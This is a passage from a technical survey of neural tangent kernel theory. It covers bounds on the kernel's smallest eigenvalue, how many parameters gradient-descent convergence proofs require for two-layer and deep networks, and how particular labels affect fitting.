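In a fixed dimension, the inputs cannot remain far apart as their number grows. Suppose n points on the unit sphere in d dimensions are at least δ apart. Caps of radius δ/2 around them do not overlap, and each covers a share of the sphere of order δ^(d−1). So n is at most of order δ^(−(d−1)), which means δ is at most of order n^(−1/(d−1)), even for the best arrangement. If the points are random, the closest pair is typically nearer still, at a distance of order n^(−2/(d−1)), because there are about n²/2 pairs and each is within δ with probability of order δ^(d−1).

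Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, turned this geometry into bounds on σ₀² for ReLU networks with output factor 1/√m and both layers trained. They require every input to be at least δ away from every other input and from its opposite, with d ≥ 3. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability

σ₀² is at least of order δ² (1 + d log(1/δ)/log d)⁻³

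and at most of order δ′, the distance between the two closest inputs. For fixed d the lower bound is δ² apart from logarithms. If d grows, it also loses a factor of about d³.

The upper bound uses the difference between the gradients of the two closest inputs. For the lower bound, Karhadkar and colleagues give each input xᵢ a weight uᵢ and add up the weights of the inputs in a hemisphere. If λ were tiny, there would be weights, not all small, for which these sums nearly cancel on almost every hemisphere. They rule this out by expanding the sum, as a function of the hemisphere's direction, in spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sines and cosines on a sphere. The Hermite expansion gives a lower bound of order δ/√(log n) for the same limiting kernel, and this bound is larger than theirs when δ is small. The upper bound's linear dependence on the distance is therefore correct, up to logarithms.

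For uniformly random inputs, the result puts σ₀² between n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)), apart from logarithms. The table evaluates these expressions for n = 10,000.

| Input dimension d | n^(−4/(d−1)) | n^(−2/(d−1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| 101 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The estimates of Xie and colleagues for 3,000 random inputs, given in the third section, fit this pattern. The estimated smallest eigenvalue increases by a factor of 18 as the dimension d rises from four to seven, and n^(−2/(d−1)) increases by a factor of 14.

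σ₀² stays at constant order, up to logarithmic factors, only if the input dimension d grows at least like log n. Earlier bounds, including those of Nguyen and colleagues described in the first section, assumed this growth, so they do not cover fixed d as the number of samples n grows.

### Depth

Each additional layer changes the lengths of the gradients and the angle between the hidden activations of two inputs. Terjék and González-Sánchez (2025), in *MLPs at the EOC*, calculated both effects for infinitely wide networks with activations φ(z) = az + b|z|. This family includes the identity, ReLU (a = b = 1/2) and the absolute value. They chose the variance of the weights so that signals keep the same length from layer to layer, a choice known as the edge of chaos.

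Let ψ_k be the angle between two inputs of length one at layer k, and let Δ = b²/(a² + b²), which is 0 for the identity, 1/2 for ReLU and 1 for the absolute value. Then

cos ψ_{k+1} = cos ψ_k + (2Δ/π)(sin ψ_k − ψ_k cos ψ_k).

With the weights of all layers trained, the kernel entry Θ_k for the two inputs starts at cos ψ₁ and follows

Θ_{k+1} = (1 − 2Δψ_k/π) Θ_k + cos ψ_{k+1}.

On the diagonal the angle is zero, so the entry increases by exactly one with each layer.

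If Δ is positive, the angles shrink with depth and the activations for different inputs become more alike. The factor 1 − 2Δψ_k/π nevertheless increases λ, because it reduces only the off-diagonal entries. For large k the angle is about 3π/(2Δk), so the factor is about 1 − 3/k. After l layers, these factors have multiplied the contribution of layer k by about (k/l)³, which averages 1/4 over all layers. Every off-diagonal entry therefore approaches a quarter of the diagonal entry for any inputs, provided no two are parallel. The smallest eigenvalue of such a matrix is 3/4 of the diagonal entry, or 3l/4.

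For two inputs at 0.1 radians, iterating the two equations gives the following values for the smaller eigenvalue divided by the diagonal entry.

| Layers of weights | ReLU | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The absolute value improves faster because its Δ is twice as large. The depth needed to halve an angle is inversely proportional to the initial angle, and with ReLU it is about 93 layers for an angle of 0.1 radians.

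Terjék and González-Sánchez divide K by n, so their smallest eigenvalue is about 3l/(4n) for large depth l. They also prove that the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue tends to 1 + n/3 for inputs of equal length, so more data worsen the conditioning at any depth.

With a different normalisation, the smallest eigenvalue can fall with depth instead. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use standard normal weights and divide by the square root of the width (and by √d at the input), without the factor √2 that compensates for the inputs that ReLU sets to zero. Each ReLU layer then halves the squared length of the signal. For H hidden layers, the diagonal entries of the kernel are (H + 1)/(d·2^H), which bounds the smallest eigenvalue from above. With ten hidden layers and d = 100, the diagonal entries are about 0.0001, compared with 11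 at the edge of chaos. The two kernels differ only by the constant factor d·2^H.

A well-conditioned kernel also does not guarantee useful predictions. If all off-diagonal entries are equal, the kernel does not show which inputs are similar. St-Arnaud and colleagues point out that the trained model then cannot distinguish inputs outside the training set. They avoid this by letting depth and training time grow with the amount of data at suitable rates.

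For finite deep ReLU networks, Karhadkar and colleagues scale each hidden layer by √(2/width), which preserves lengths on average. If the widths do not increase from layer to layer, their lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of K is of order δ⁴ for fixed d, up to logarithmic factors, and their upper bound is proportional to the number of layers. The lower bound does not grow with depth because the proof uses only one layer's contribution to K. They conjectured that the smallest eigenvalue grows linearly with depth, and Terjék and González-Sánchez have since proved this for the infinite-width kernel.

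With tanh, depth helps in another way. Panigrahi and colleagues rescale φ to keep the length of the activations approximately constant. The inner products between different inputs then shrink from layer to layer, and after on the order of log(1/δ) layers the Gram matrix of the last hidden layer is close to diagonal. The smallest eigenvalue of this layer's kernel is then at least exp(−c√(log n)) for some constant c, which decreases more slowly than any power of 1/n. A deep tanh network therefore avoids the problem that a shallow one has with low-dimensional data.

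Tian, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Depth-induced NTK*, let the depth instead of the width go to infinity, in a network whose output is the sum of hidden layers taken at regular intervals. With weights divided by the square root of the width and inputs of length about √d, they prove a lower bound of order d on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. For ReLU, inputs of this length already multiply the kernel by d, so growth in d does not indicate better conditioning.

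*Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) gives an explicit lower bound on the eigenvalues of the limiting covariance matrix of the random network's outputs. It allows any Lipschitz activation and weights that need not be normally distributed, multiplied by √(C/width) for a constant C. Although this matrix is not the tangent kernel, the bound also applies to λ if the variance of the biases is at most one, because the output layer's contribution to the tangent kernel is then at least as large as the covariance matrix.

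### A rank test for differential equations

When a network has to satisfy a differential equation, several conditions may apply at the same point, so we can no longer use the angles between inputs to tell whether the rows of J are independent. Lyu proved in 2026 that, for linear conditions, we can determine whether λ is positive before choosing any weights.

For a network with one hidden layer with biases, output factor 1/√m and a smooth, non-polynomial activation such as tanh, Lyu proves a rank test that can be applied to each point separately. Each condition imposed at a point gives a row listing the coefficients of the function and its derivatives. The limiting kernel is positive definite exactly when the rows at every point are linearly independent. For example, suppose a function g must satisfy g′ + g = 0 at the point 0, and the boundary conditions prescribe both g(0) and g′(0). The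 coefficients of g and g′ give the rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Three rows with two entries are always dependent, so the kernel is singular. If one boundary condition is dropped, the remaining two rows are independent.

Ordinary regression is the special case with one condition per point, g(xᵢ) = yᵢ, and the test then requires only that the inputs be distinct. Parallel inputs are allowed because the network has biases. Terjék and González-Sánchez note that appending the same nonzero constant to each input has an equivalent effect in networks without biases, because it makes distinct inputs non-parallel.

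The argument resembles that of Du and colleagues. If λ is zero, some combination of the rows vanishes for almost every hidden unit. Because the activation is analytic, the combination then vanishes for all hidden weights, which forces a linear relation among the conditions themselves.

Lyu extends the test to conditions that involve integrals. Programs normally evaluate these integrals as finite sums, in which case the test again checks whether one finite matrix has full rank. For exact integrals, one can apply the conditions to polynomials of increasing degree. If the conditions are independent, the matrix will have full rank once the degree is high enough, but the required degree is not known in advance, so a failed test at a given degree is inconclusive.

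A positive test result does not show how large λ is. In Lyu's experiment with nearly dependent constraints, described in the first section, the kernels had full rank but training was still slow. Quantitative bounds exist only for special cases. Lyu reports that in 2026 Jin and Wu bounded the largest and smallest eigenvalues for the Poisson equation in at least three dimensions, with separated points and powers of ReLU as activations.

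All eleven sets of constraints in the 770 training runs from the previous section passed the test before training. Lyu trained each set at seven widths, with ten random starts per width, for 3,000 steps of gradient descent. At width 16, the smallest eigenvalue stayed above half its infinite-width value at every checkpoint in only 17 of 110 runs, but the loss also fell in the other 93.

The width that the convergence theorem requires for the same constraints ranges from 9.3 × 10¹⁶ to 4.5 × 10³¹ hidden units, whereas the largest network in these runs had 16,384. One term in the requirement is proportional to 1/λ³, so it becomes a thousand times larger when the eigenvalue λ is ten times smaller.

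Lyu also trained networks with two and three hidden layers. The loss again fell in every run, though the smallest eigenvalue at the start was lower than with one hidden layer. The rank test is unproven for these networks and for nonlinear equations. In a nonlinear equation such as g·g′ = 0, the gradient depends on the current values of g and g′, so the coefficients in the test would change during training.

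## How many parameters the condition requires, 2019 to 2026

The bounds on λ describe infinitely wide networks. A finite network needs enough parameters to make σ₀ bounded below at the start, and may need many more to keep σ_min bounded below until training has converged. For the network of Du and colleagues, Kim, Lozano and Yang (2020), in *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks*, quote a width of order n²/λ² for the first condition and n⁶/λ⁴ for the second, leaving out logarithms and the failure probability. With n = 1,000 and λ = 0.1, these expressions equal 10⁸ and 10²².

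Neither number can be below n, since σ₀ is zero when p is less than n, but networks in practice come fairly close to this limit. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022) write in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* that about a million parameters are enough to fit random labels on the 50,000 images of CIFAR10, and 24 million are enough for 1.2 million images from ImageNet, or about 20 parameters per image in both cases.

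### From the limiting kernel to a finite network

In the two-layer ReLU network with output factor 1/√m and unit-norm inputs, K is a sum of m matrices Z₁, …, Z_m, one per hidden unit. Entry (i, k) of Zⱼ is (xᵢ · x_k)/m if unit j is active on both inputs, and zero otherwise. The Zⱼ are independent and have no negative eigenvalues, and the expected value of their sum is K∞.

The entry-by-entry comparison of Du and colleagues, which needs a width of order n²/λ², allows for all n² errors in K working together. Independent units rarely produce such errors, and a matrix Chernoff bound, which treats the sum as a whole, takes advantage of that. If no Zⱼ has operator norm above B, then

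P(σ₀² ≤ λ/2) ≤ n e^(−0.15 λ/B).

Since no Zⱼ has a negative eigenvalue, a few units with unusually large gradients can't make σ₀ small. It is small only if many units contribute too little in the same direction.

Let ‖X‖ be the operator norm of the matrix of inputs. Each Zⱼ has norm at most ‖X‖²/m, so a width of

m ≥ 6.5 (‖X‖²/λ) log(n/δ)

is enough, with failure probability δ. If the inputs all point in nearly the same direction, ‖X‖² is close to n. For random inputs with n ≥ d it is only of order n/d. When λ is of constant order, the requirement is then that md be of order n log n, which exceeds the minimum from counting only by a logarithm.

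For 1,000 random inputs in 100 dimensions, ‖X‖² is about 17. With λ = 0.1 and a failure probability of 1%, the Chernoff bound requires about 13,000 units, and the entrywise argument requires on the order of 10⁸. The network needs at least ten units to have as many parameters as training inputs.

Montanari and Zhong (2020) proved a bound at almost the minimum parameter count for inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere. According to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026), σ₀² is at least a constant if m is of order n/d, up to logarithmic factors, and n grows no faster than a power of d. Montanari and Zhong expanded the kernel in spherical harmonics, which also gives the exact limit of its smallest eigenvalue. Bombari and colleagues point out that the result needs a width of at least order d and that nobody knows how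 to do the expansion for more than one hidden layer.

### Deep networks at the starting point

For a deep network, it is enough to bound one layer's term in K from below, as Du, Lee and colleagues do in their proof. That term is the entrywise product of two matrices of inner products between examples. One matrix uses the activations that enter the layer, and the other uses the derivatives of the output with respect to the units that the layer feeds. By an inequality of Schur, the smallest eigenvalue of the product is at least the smallest eigenvalue of one matrix times the smallest diagonal entry of the other. It is therefore enough for the n-by-m matrix of one hidden layer's activations to have a smallest singular value well above zero.

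Nguyen and colleagues used this for deep ReLU networks. One layer with about n log n log(n/δ) units is enough, wherever it is in the network, and the other widths need to grow only like powers of log n. The inputs must be independent draws from a distribution under which Lipschitz functions are rarely far from their mean, such as the normal distribution. Comparing a deep network with its infinite-width limit entry by entry requires much wider layers. The estimate available to them needed a width of order ε⁻⁴ for an error of ε in each entry, and ε must be of order λ/n, so every layer would need a width of order n⁴.

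This argument cannot work for layers with fewer than n units, because their activations form a matrix of rank below n. If all layers have width n, the network has about n² parameters, far more than the minimum given by counting parameters and equations.

Bombari and colleagues avoided this obstacle by considering the weights between the last two hidden layers. For these weights, each example's row of J contains every product of an activation in one layer and a derivative at the next. If both layers have m units, the row has m² entries. The n rows can be linearly independent once m² exceeds n, even though the matrices of activations and derivatives each have rank at most m. About √n units per layer could therefore be enough.

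In the proof, Bombari and colleagues first fix the weights, so the rows of J are independent random vectors because the inputs are independent. They then subtract the mean from the activations, from the derivatives and finally from the products, and show that this changes the smallest eigenvalue only slightly. A theorem about random matrices with independent rows then gives the lower bound. For smooth activations, σ₀² is at least of order m² if m² is much larger than n log⁸ n. Widths may increase by at most a constant factor from one layer to the next, so no width can be much larger than d, and n can be at most about d².

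The power of the logarithm matters in practice. For n = 50,000, log⁸ n is about 2 × 10⁸, so the condition taken literally requires layers with millions of units, whereas √n is 224. Bombari and colleagues found that the smallest eigenvalue grew linearly with d², as the theorem predicts, in much narrower sigmoid networks with two hidden layers of width d and up to 3,000 examples.

### A smaller probability of failure

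Banerjee and colleagues proved that, for deep networks with factors of 1/√width, a width of order n log² n keeps σ₀² above a constant. The probability that their bound fails decreases like 1/m. Tsipory and colleagues later made this probability exponentially small and allowed other normalisations.

Let λ₁ be the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix E[φ(u)φ(u)ᵀ], where u lists the n values that a random unit in the first hidden layer receives from the n examples. Let s be the fixed factor in front of the output. If every hidden layer has width m and

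m is at least of order (n/λ₁) log(n/λ₁) log n,

then σ₀² ≥ c₀s²mλ₁ with probability at least

1 − exp(−c₁ m / ((n/λ₁) log(n/λ₁))),

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. The depth must stay constant, the inputs must have equal length, and φ must have bounded slope and be zero at zero. For s = 1 the bound on σ₀² grows with m, and for s = 1/√m it is of order λ₁. Apart from their length, the inputs matter only through λ₁, which is of constant order for uniformly random points on a sphere if n grows like a power of d.

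The proof uses the gradient with respect to the output weights. Write aⱼ for the vector of activations of unit j on the n examples. K is then at least s² times the sum of the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ. A Chernoff bound needs a limit on the norm of each matrix, ‖aⱼ‖², but normally distributed weights occasionally produce a very long aⱼ. Tsipory and colleagues discard all units with ‖aⱼ‖² above a threshold of order n log(n/λ₁), which can only lower the smallest eigenvalue of the sum. Very few units exceed the threshold, so the average matrix changes by less than λ₁/2 in operator norm, and by Weyl's inequality its smallest eigenvalue falls by no more than that. The Chernoff bound for the remaining units gives a failure probability of at most

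n exp(−c m λ₁ / (n log(n/λ₁))),

and the extra factor log n in the width absorbs the n in front.

Doubling the width m squares a failure probability that decays exponentially in m, but only halves one of 1/m. Tsipory and colleagues need the exponentially small probability for a theorem on noisy training, because their proof bounds the probability of rare events during training using their probability at initialisation. Their argument again relies on the activations of a single layer, so it doesn't cover widths below n.

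### Smooth two-layer networks during training

The fourth section derived the requirement that md be much larger than n² from the ratio L·r₀/σ₀². Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, had already proved it for gradient descent. They use inputs of length one, standard normal hidden weights, and fixed output weights ±‖y‖/√(mn), half of each sign, which make the initial predictions about as large as typical labels. For softplus units and n random inputs on the sphere, with n between d and a small multiple of d², gradient descent reaches an exact fit if

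√(md) ≥ Cn

for some constant C. Each step multiplies the residual by at most 1 − cd/n, so a given accuracy takes on the order of n/d steps. The weights move a distance of order √n in total, which is small next to their initial norm of √(md).

The gain over Du and colleagues, who added up the changes in all n² entries of K, comes from measuring the change of J as a whole. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi multiply the total movement by a Lipschitz constant of order ‖X‖/√m. For random inputs this gives a change in J of order

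√(n/d) · √n/√m = n/√(md),

which has to stay below σ₀, here of constant order.

In 2021, Song and colleagues reduced the requirement to below n² for bounded activations and standard initial weights. Tsipory and colleagues report that the condition requires md of order n^(3/2) with an assumed bound on the output weights, and n^(5/3) without it. The bound helps because J changes faster when the output weights are large, as explained in the fourth section.

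### Sign changes in ReLU networks

With ReLU, J changes only where a unit switches on or off. The weights again move a total distance of about √n. The counting argument of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, from the third section, then shows that for any one input at most a share of about (n/m)^(1/3) of the units switch. The squared change in J is at most ‖X‖² times the largest such share. For random inputs it stays small if

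(n/d) · (n/m)^(1/3)

is small, which means that m must be above n⁴/d³. This is the requirement that Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove for ReLU. With a smooth activation, n/m takes the place of its cube root, and the same calculation gives n²/d.

Razborov (2022) compared several proofs for random inputs on the sphere in *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks*. For these inputs, the proof of Song and Yang (2019) needs a width of n⁴/d², while the original proof of Du and colleagues needs n⁶. Song and Yang's condition contains two quantities that depend on how the inputs are spread, which here are about n/d and √(n/d).

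Razborov lowered the requirement to the larger of n and n⁴/d⁴, up to logarithmic factors, by distinguishing two ways J could change too much. Many switches could occur across all the inputs, or a smaller number could be concentrated on a few inputs.

If a weight vector changes by δ, the squares of the n numbers δ · xᵢ add up to at most ‖X‖²‖δ‖², or about (n/d)‖δ‖², so their average is at most about ‖δ‖²/d. The average is this small because random inputs point in all directions and most are nearly perpendicular to δ. If the switches are spread over all inputs, this reduces their share to about (n/(dm))^(1/3), and the width m must exceed n⁴/d⁴. If the switches concentrate on d inputs or fewer, the average over those inputs can be larger, but the matrix of those inputs alone has a norm of constant order, so it is enough for n/m to be small.

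Razborov also treats networks in which both layers learn. Changing the initial size of the weights in one layer has the same effect as changing that layer's step size. If the variance of every weight is one over the number of inputs to its layer, the output layer learns relatively fast, and the proof relies on that layer's convergence. This case requires m to exceed both n and n²/d. An earlier result by Nguyen required m to exceed both nd and n².

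### One wide layer during training

The first proofs for deep networks required every hidden layer to be wide. Nguyen and Mondelli (2020), in *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer*, need this only for the first hidden layer. From the second hidden layer on, widths must not increase, and the slope of φ must lie between a positive constant and one. Under these conditions the gradient with respect to the second weight matrix has norm at least

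σ_min(F) · (product of the smallest singular values of the later weight matrices) · ‖r‖,

up to a constant that depends on depth, where F is the n-by-m matrix of first-layer activations. This yields a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality without any comparison with an infinite-width limit. The proof then has to show only that F and the later weight matrices stay well away from losing rank.

For standard normal initialisation with variance one over the number of inputs, and inputs of length √d, the main condition is roughly that σ_min(F)² exceed the product of three quantities:

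- the root of the sum of all squared input coordinates, √(nd)
- the initial residual, of order √n
- the norm of the first weight matrix, of order √(m/d)

Their product is n√m. Since σ_min(F)² is of order m, the first layer must have about n² units, while the later layers can have constant width. The condition would be much easier to satisfy if the norm of the first weight matrix did not grow with m.

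Nguyen and Mondelli also describe initialisations for which n units are enough. They set the second weight matrix to zero or close to zero and make the later matrices large. This keeps the initial output nearly zero, so r₀ does not grow, while the large later weights increase the gradient with respect to the second matrix. The effect is much the same as that of a large output scale α.

### The requirements side by side

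The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on depth. It also treats the eigenvalues of the limiting kernels as constants, except in rows where λ or λ₁ appears. "Standard" means normally distributed weights with variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to the layer, and no further factor.

| Result | Bound holds | Network | Inputs | Normalisation | Requirement |
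|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montanari and Zhong | At the start | Two-layer | Uniform on a sphere | Output factor 1/√m | md above n |
| Nguyen and colleagues | At the start | Deep, ReLU | Independent, concentrated | Normal weights of any variance | One layer of width n |
| Bombari and colleagues | At the start | Deep, smooth | Independent, concentrated | Standard, output weights of constant variance | m² above n |
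| Banerjee and colleagues | At the start | Deep, smooth | λ₁ positive | Factors of 1/√width | m above n |
| Tsipory and colleagues | At the start | Deep, smooth | Equal length, λ₁ positive | Standard or factors of 1/√width | m above n/λ₁ |
| Du and colleagues | During training | Two-layer, ReLU | No two parallel | Output factor 1/√m | m above n⁶/λ⁴ |
| Song and Yang | During training | Two-layer, ReLU | Random on a sphere | Output factor 1/√m | m above n⁴/d² |
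| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | During training | Two-layer, ReLU | Random on a sphere | Output weights ±‖y‖/√(mn) | m above n⁴/d³ |
| Razborov | During training | Two-layer, ReLU | Random on a sphere | Weights of constant size | m above n and n⁴/d⁴ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | During training | Two-layer, smooth | Random on a sphere | Output weights ±‖y‖/√(mn) | md above n² |
| Song and colleagues | During training | Two-layer, bounded activation | Separated | Standard | md above n^(5/3) |
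| Nguyen and Mondelli | During training | Deep, smooth | Random on a sphere | Standard | First layer above n² |
| Nguyen and Mondelli | During training | Deep, smooth | Almost any | Second matrix near zero, later ones large | First layer of width n |
| Montanari and Zhong | During training | Two-layer | Uniform on a sphere | Output scale α above n/√(md) | md above n |
| Bombari and colleagues | During training | Deep, smooth | Independent, concentrated | Mirrored, greatly enlarged output weights | m² above n |

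For n = 100,000 examples and input dimension d = 1,000, the proof by Du and colleagues requires a two-layer ReLU network with 10³⁰ hidden units. The required width falls to 10¹⁴ in Song and Yang's proof, 10¹¹ in Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's and 10⁸ in Razborov's. For smooth activations, the bounds are 10⁷ and, from Song and colleagues, about 200,000. A network with 100 hidden units would have as many hidden weights as there are examples.

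*Towards moderate overparameterization* points out that a network of width slightly above n can fit the labels with its hidden weights left at their random values, by solving a least-squares problem for the output weights. This width is therefore a useful benchmark. When n ≥ d, a width of n²/d is at least n, and so is Razborov's requirement. The n^(5/3) bound falls below the benchmark once d exceeds n^(2/3).

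### The gap between n and n²

A large output scale α lowers the requirement for a smooth two-layer network with zero initial output to md of order n log n (see the fourth section). Montanari and Zhong's convergence result for gradient flow needs α to be at least of order n/√(md). For such initialisations, the gap has closed up to logarithmic factors.

Bombari and colleagues do the same for deep networks. They duplicate the units of the last hidden layer and give the copies opposite output weights, so that the initial output is zero, and they multiply the variance of the output weights by d³n². With n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, as for CIFAR10, this makes the output weights about 8.5 billion times larger, so the other weights hardly have to move. No one would train a network from such weights in practice. The experiment accompanying the theorem used ordinary initial weights and the Adam optimiser,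 and networks with three hidden ReLU layers of width d fitted random targets once d² was of the order of n.

With an output scale of constant order, the gap remains open in theory but does not appear in experiments. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi trained two-layer networks with softplus and ReLU units on random inputs and random labels, varying m and d for a fixed number of examples. The networks fitted the labels once md exceeded n by a constant factor. Razborov concludes from similar experiments that the theoretical requirement could be lowered almost to md of order n. In Lyu's experiments, the loss also fell at widths many orders of magnitude below those covered by the guarantee.

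A calculation for smooth activations suggests why the proofs require so many parameters. Let md be 100 times n, with n = 10,000, and suppose that σ_min stays of constant order, so that the weights move a distance of about √n. A typical row of J has length of order one and, by the sum of squares used for ReLU above, changes by about √(n/(md)) = 0.1. If the changes in the 10,000 rows pointed in unrelated directions, the operator norm of the change in J would also be about 0.1, and σ_min would barely move. If they all pointed in the same direction, the norm would be √n times as large, or 10. The bound n/√(md) in the proof of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi equals this larger number, so it covers the case where all rows change in the same way. Some alignment is likely, since the same residuals determine the updates to all the weights. To reach md of order n without a large output scale, a proof along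 these lines would have to show that the alignment stays weak.

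## Labels, losses and optimisers for which the smallest singular value says too little, since 2019

A guarantee in terms of σ_min holds for every label vector of a given length, including the hardest to fit. Real labels are usually easier, and since 2019 several groups have calculated how much easier. Others have studied losses and optimisers for which σ_min matters less.

### The distance for a particular label vector

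As the first section showed, the squared distance from the starting point to the end of gradient flow in the linearised model is

c₁²/σ₁² + … + c_n²/σ_n² = r(θ₀)ᵀK⁻¹r(θ₀),

where cᵢ is the component of the initial residual in the i-th singular direction. The sum reaches its upper bound r₀²/σ_min² only if the entire residual lies in the weakest direction.

One example is a very wide two-layer ReLU network with output factor 1/√m and initial output zero, whose hidden weights are trained on 10,000 random unit-length inputs in 100 dimensions. The smallest eigenvalue of K∞ is then about 0.09, so σ₀ is about 0.3. If the labels have typical size 1, r₀ is about 100 and the worst-case distance is about 330.

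Suppose the labels are a linear function of the input, y = β · x, with ‖β‖ = 10 so that they have typical size 1. Adding 2bⱼβ/√m to each weight vector wⱼ fits the labels in the linearised model, because about half of the units are active on any input and their contributions add up to β · x. This change has total length 2‖β‖ = 20. Gradient flow finds the shortest change that fits, so it moves the weights a distance of at most 20.

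If the labels are random signs, each cᵢ² averages 1, so the mean squared distance is the sum of all 1/σᵢ². The linear part of the kernel K is confined to 100 directions. In the other 9,900, the eigenvalues σᵢ² of K average about 0.25, so the root-mean-square distance is at least √(9,900/0.25), or about 200.

| Labels of typical size 1 | Distance in the linearised model |
|---|---|
| Linear function of the input | at most 20 |
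| Random signs | between 200 and 330 |
| Residual in the weakest direction | 330 |

With more inputs from the same distribution, the bound for linear labels stays at 20, while the worst case grows at least like √n.

### Duplicate inputs

If the same input occurs twice in the training set, σ_min is zero and the bound r₀/σ_min is infinite. The direction with singular value zero is u = (1, −1)/√2 on the two copies.

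If both copies have the same label, the second copy only gives the example double weight. The model makes the same prediction for both copies at every θ, so the residual never has a component along u. The path argument of the second section therefore still works, with σ_min replaced by the smallest factor by which Jᵀ stretches vectors perpendicular to u.

If the labels are 1 and −1, no model can fit both. The best prediction is 0, and the loss cannot fall below 1. Lyu's experiment with three dependent constraints also has one target that the network can fit and one that it cannot.

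If two inputs are almost equal, the parameters have to move far only when the labels are opposite, as with the two nearly parallel gradients in the first section. However, the model can now make different predictions for the two inputs, so the residual may gain a component in the weak direction as the Jacobian J changes.

### True and random labels

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, wanted to explain why networks fit random labels more slowly than true ones. The proof by Du and colleagues gives the same rate for both. For the same two-layer ReLU network, Arora and colleagues prove that after N steps of size η

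‖r‖ = √( Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)^(2N) (vᵢᵀy)² ) ± ε,

where λᵢ and vᵢ are the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of K∞. Labels that lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are fast to fit.

The formula assumes an initial output close to zero, which is achieved by multiplying the initial weights by a small factor κ. This leaves K unchanged, since the derivative of ReLU depends only on the sign of its argument. But with smaller weights, a smaller movement can switch a unit on or off, so the network must be wider. With the largest κ that the theorem allows, the required width is of order n⁸/(λ⁴ε⁴δ⁶), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue and δ the failure probability. The theorem describes training for a particular label vector, but its width requirement still depends on λ.

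Arora and colleagues used 10,000 training images from two classes of CIFAR, and the same number from two classes of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their networks had 10,000 hidden units, whereas the theorem requires at least 10³². They trained each network on the true labels, on random labels, and on labels given by the eigenvector of K∞ with the smallest eigenvalue. The loss fell fastest for the true labels, which lay largely along the top eigenvectors, and extremely slowly for the labels given by the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. The random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors.

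They also prove a bound on the error on new inputs, for losses between 0 and 1. Its main term is

√(2 yᵀK∞⁻¹y / n),

which is √(2/n) times the distance in the linearised model. One can compute it from the data before training. In the example above it is at most 0.28 for the linear labels. For random signs its root mean square is at least 2 in any data set with inputs of length one, because the eigenvalues of K∞ average 1/2. A bound above 1 is empty, as it should be for labels that nobody can predict. When Arora and colleagues replaced a growing share of the true labels with random ones, this quantity and the test error rose together.

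For labels of the form (β · x)^q, where q is 1 or even, they show that √(yᵀK∞⁻¹y) is at most 3q‖β‖^q for any number of examples. The result doesn't cover odd powers above the first, which are also missing from the expansion of K∞ in the fifth section.

### Leaving the weak directions unfitted

If a small remaining error is acceptable, training can stop before the weakest directions matter. Under gradient flow, ½‖r‖² falls at the rate ‖Jᵀr‖², which is the squared speed of the parameters. The integral of the squared speed is therefore at most r₀²/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the path up to time t is no longer than

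r₀√(t/2).

This bound holds for any differentiable model, even if σ_min is zero. In the linearised model, residual components with singular values above a threshold τ shrink within a time of order 1/τ², and the parameters move at most about r₀/τ in that time. τ replaces σ_min in both estimates.

Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure*, split the Jacobian's singular directions at a threshold τ. They call the span of those with singular values above τ the information space and the span of the rest the nuisance space. For two-layer networks with a smooth activation, they bound the classification error on new inputs after a number of steps proportional to 1/τ². One term in the bound depends on the part of the label vector in the nuisance space, which training leaves unfitted.

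If τ is a fixed multiple of n^(1/4)√‖X‖, where ‖X‖ is the operator norm of the input matrix, the required width grows only like log n. But it also grows with the inverse eighth power of that multiple, so halving τ makes the required width 256 times larger. When τ equals the square root of the kernel's smallest eigenvalue λ, the nuisance space disappears and the required width is of order n²‖X‖⁴/λ⁴, up to a logarithmic factor.

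Clustered data suit this approach. Suppose each of q classes consists of s clusters, and all inputs in a cluster are identical. A network with one output per class then has a Jacobian of rank at most q²s, whatever the number of examples n, and the labels lie entirely in the information space. Oymak and colleagues prove that a width of order q⁸s⁴, up to logarithms, is enough, and this width does not depend on n. Their theorem allows noise in the inputs with a standard deviation of at most order q/n. With ten classes, 50,000 examples and inputs of length about one, this is about 0.0002, so the inputs in a cluster must be nearly identical.

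They also measured real data, using 9,999 CIFAR10 images from three classes and a ResNet20, a small residual network. With three outputs per image, the label vector has about 30,000 entries. They took the 50 strongest directions as the information space. Projecting a random vector onto this space would keep only about 4% of its length. The table gives the fraction of the label vector's length that the projection keeps.

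| Labels | Jacobian before training | Jacobian after training |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.724 | 0.987 |
| Half of them replaced by a wrong class | 0.587 | 0.751 |

Part of this alignment does not depend on the images. Each label consists of a one and two zeros, so a third of the squared length of any label vector lies along the constant vector, which alone would give a fraction of 0.577. If the constant vector lies in the information space, as seems likely, the classes account for only about 19% of the squared length for the true labels before training, and about 1% for the corrupted ones. The alignment is much stronger after training, but J has changed by then, so these later values could not have been calculated at initialisation.

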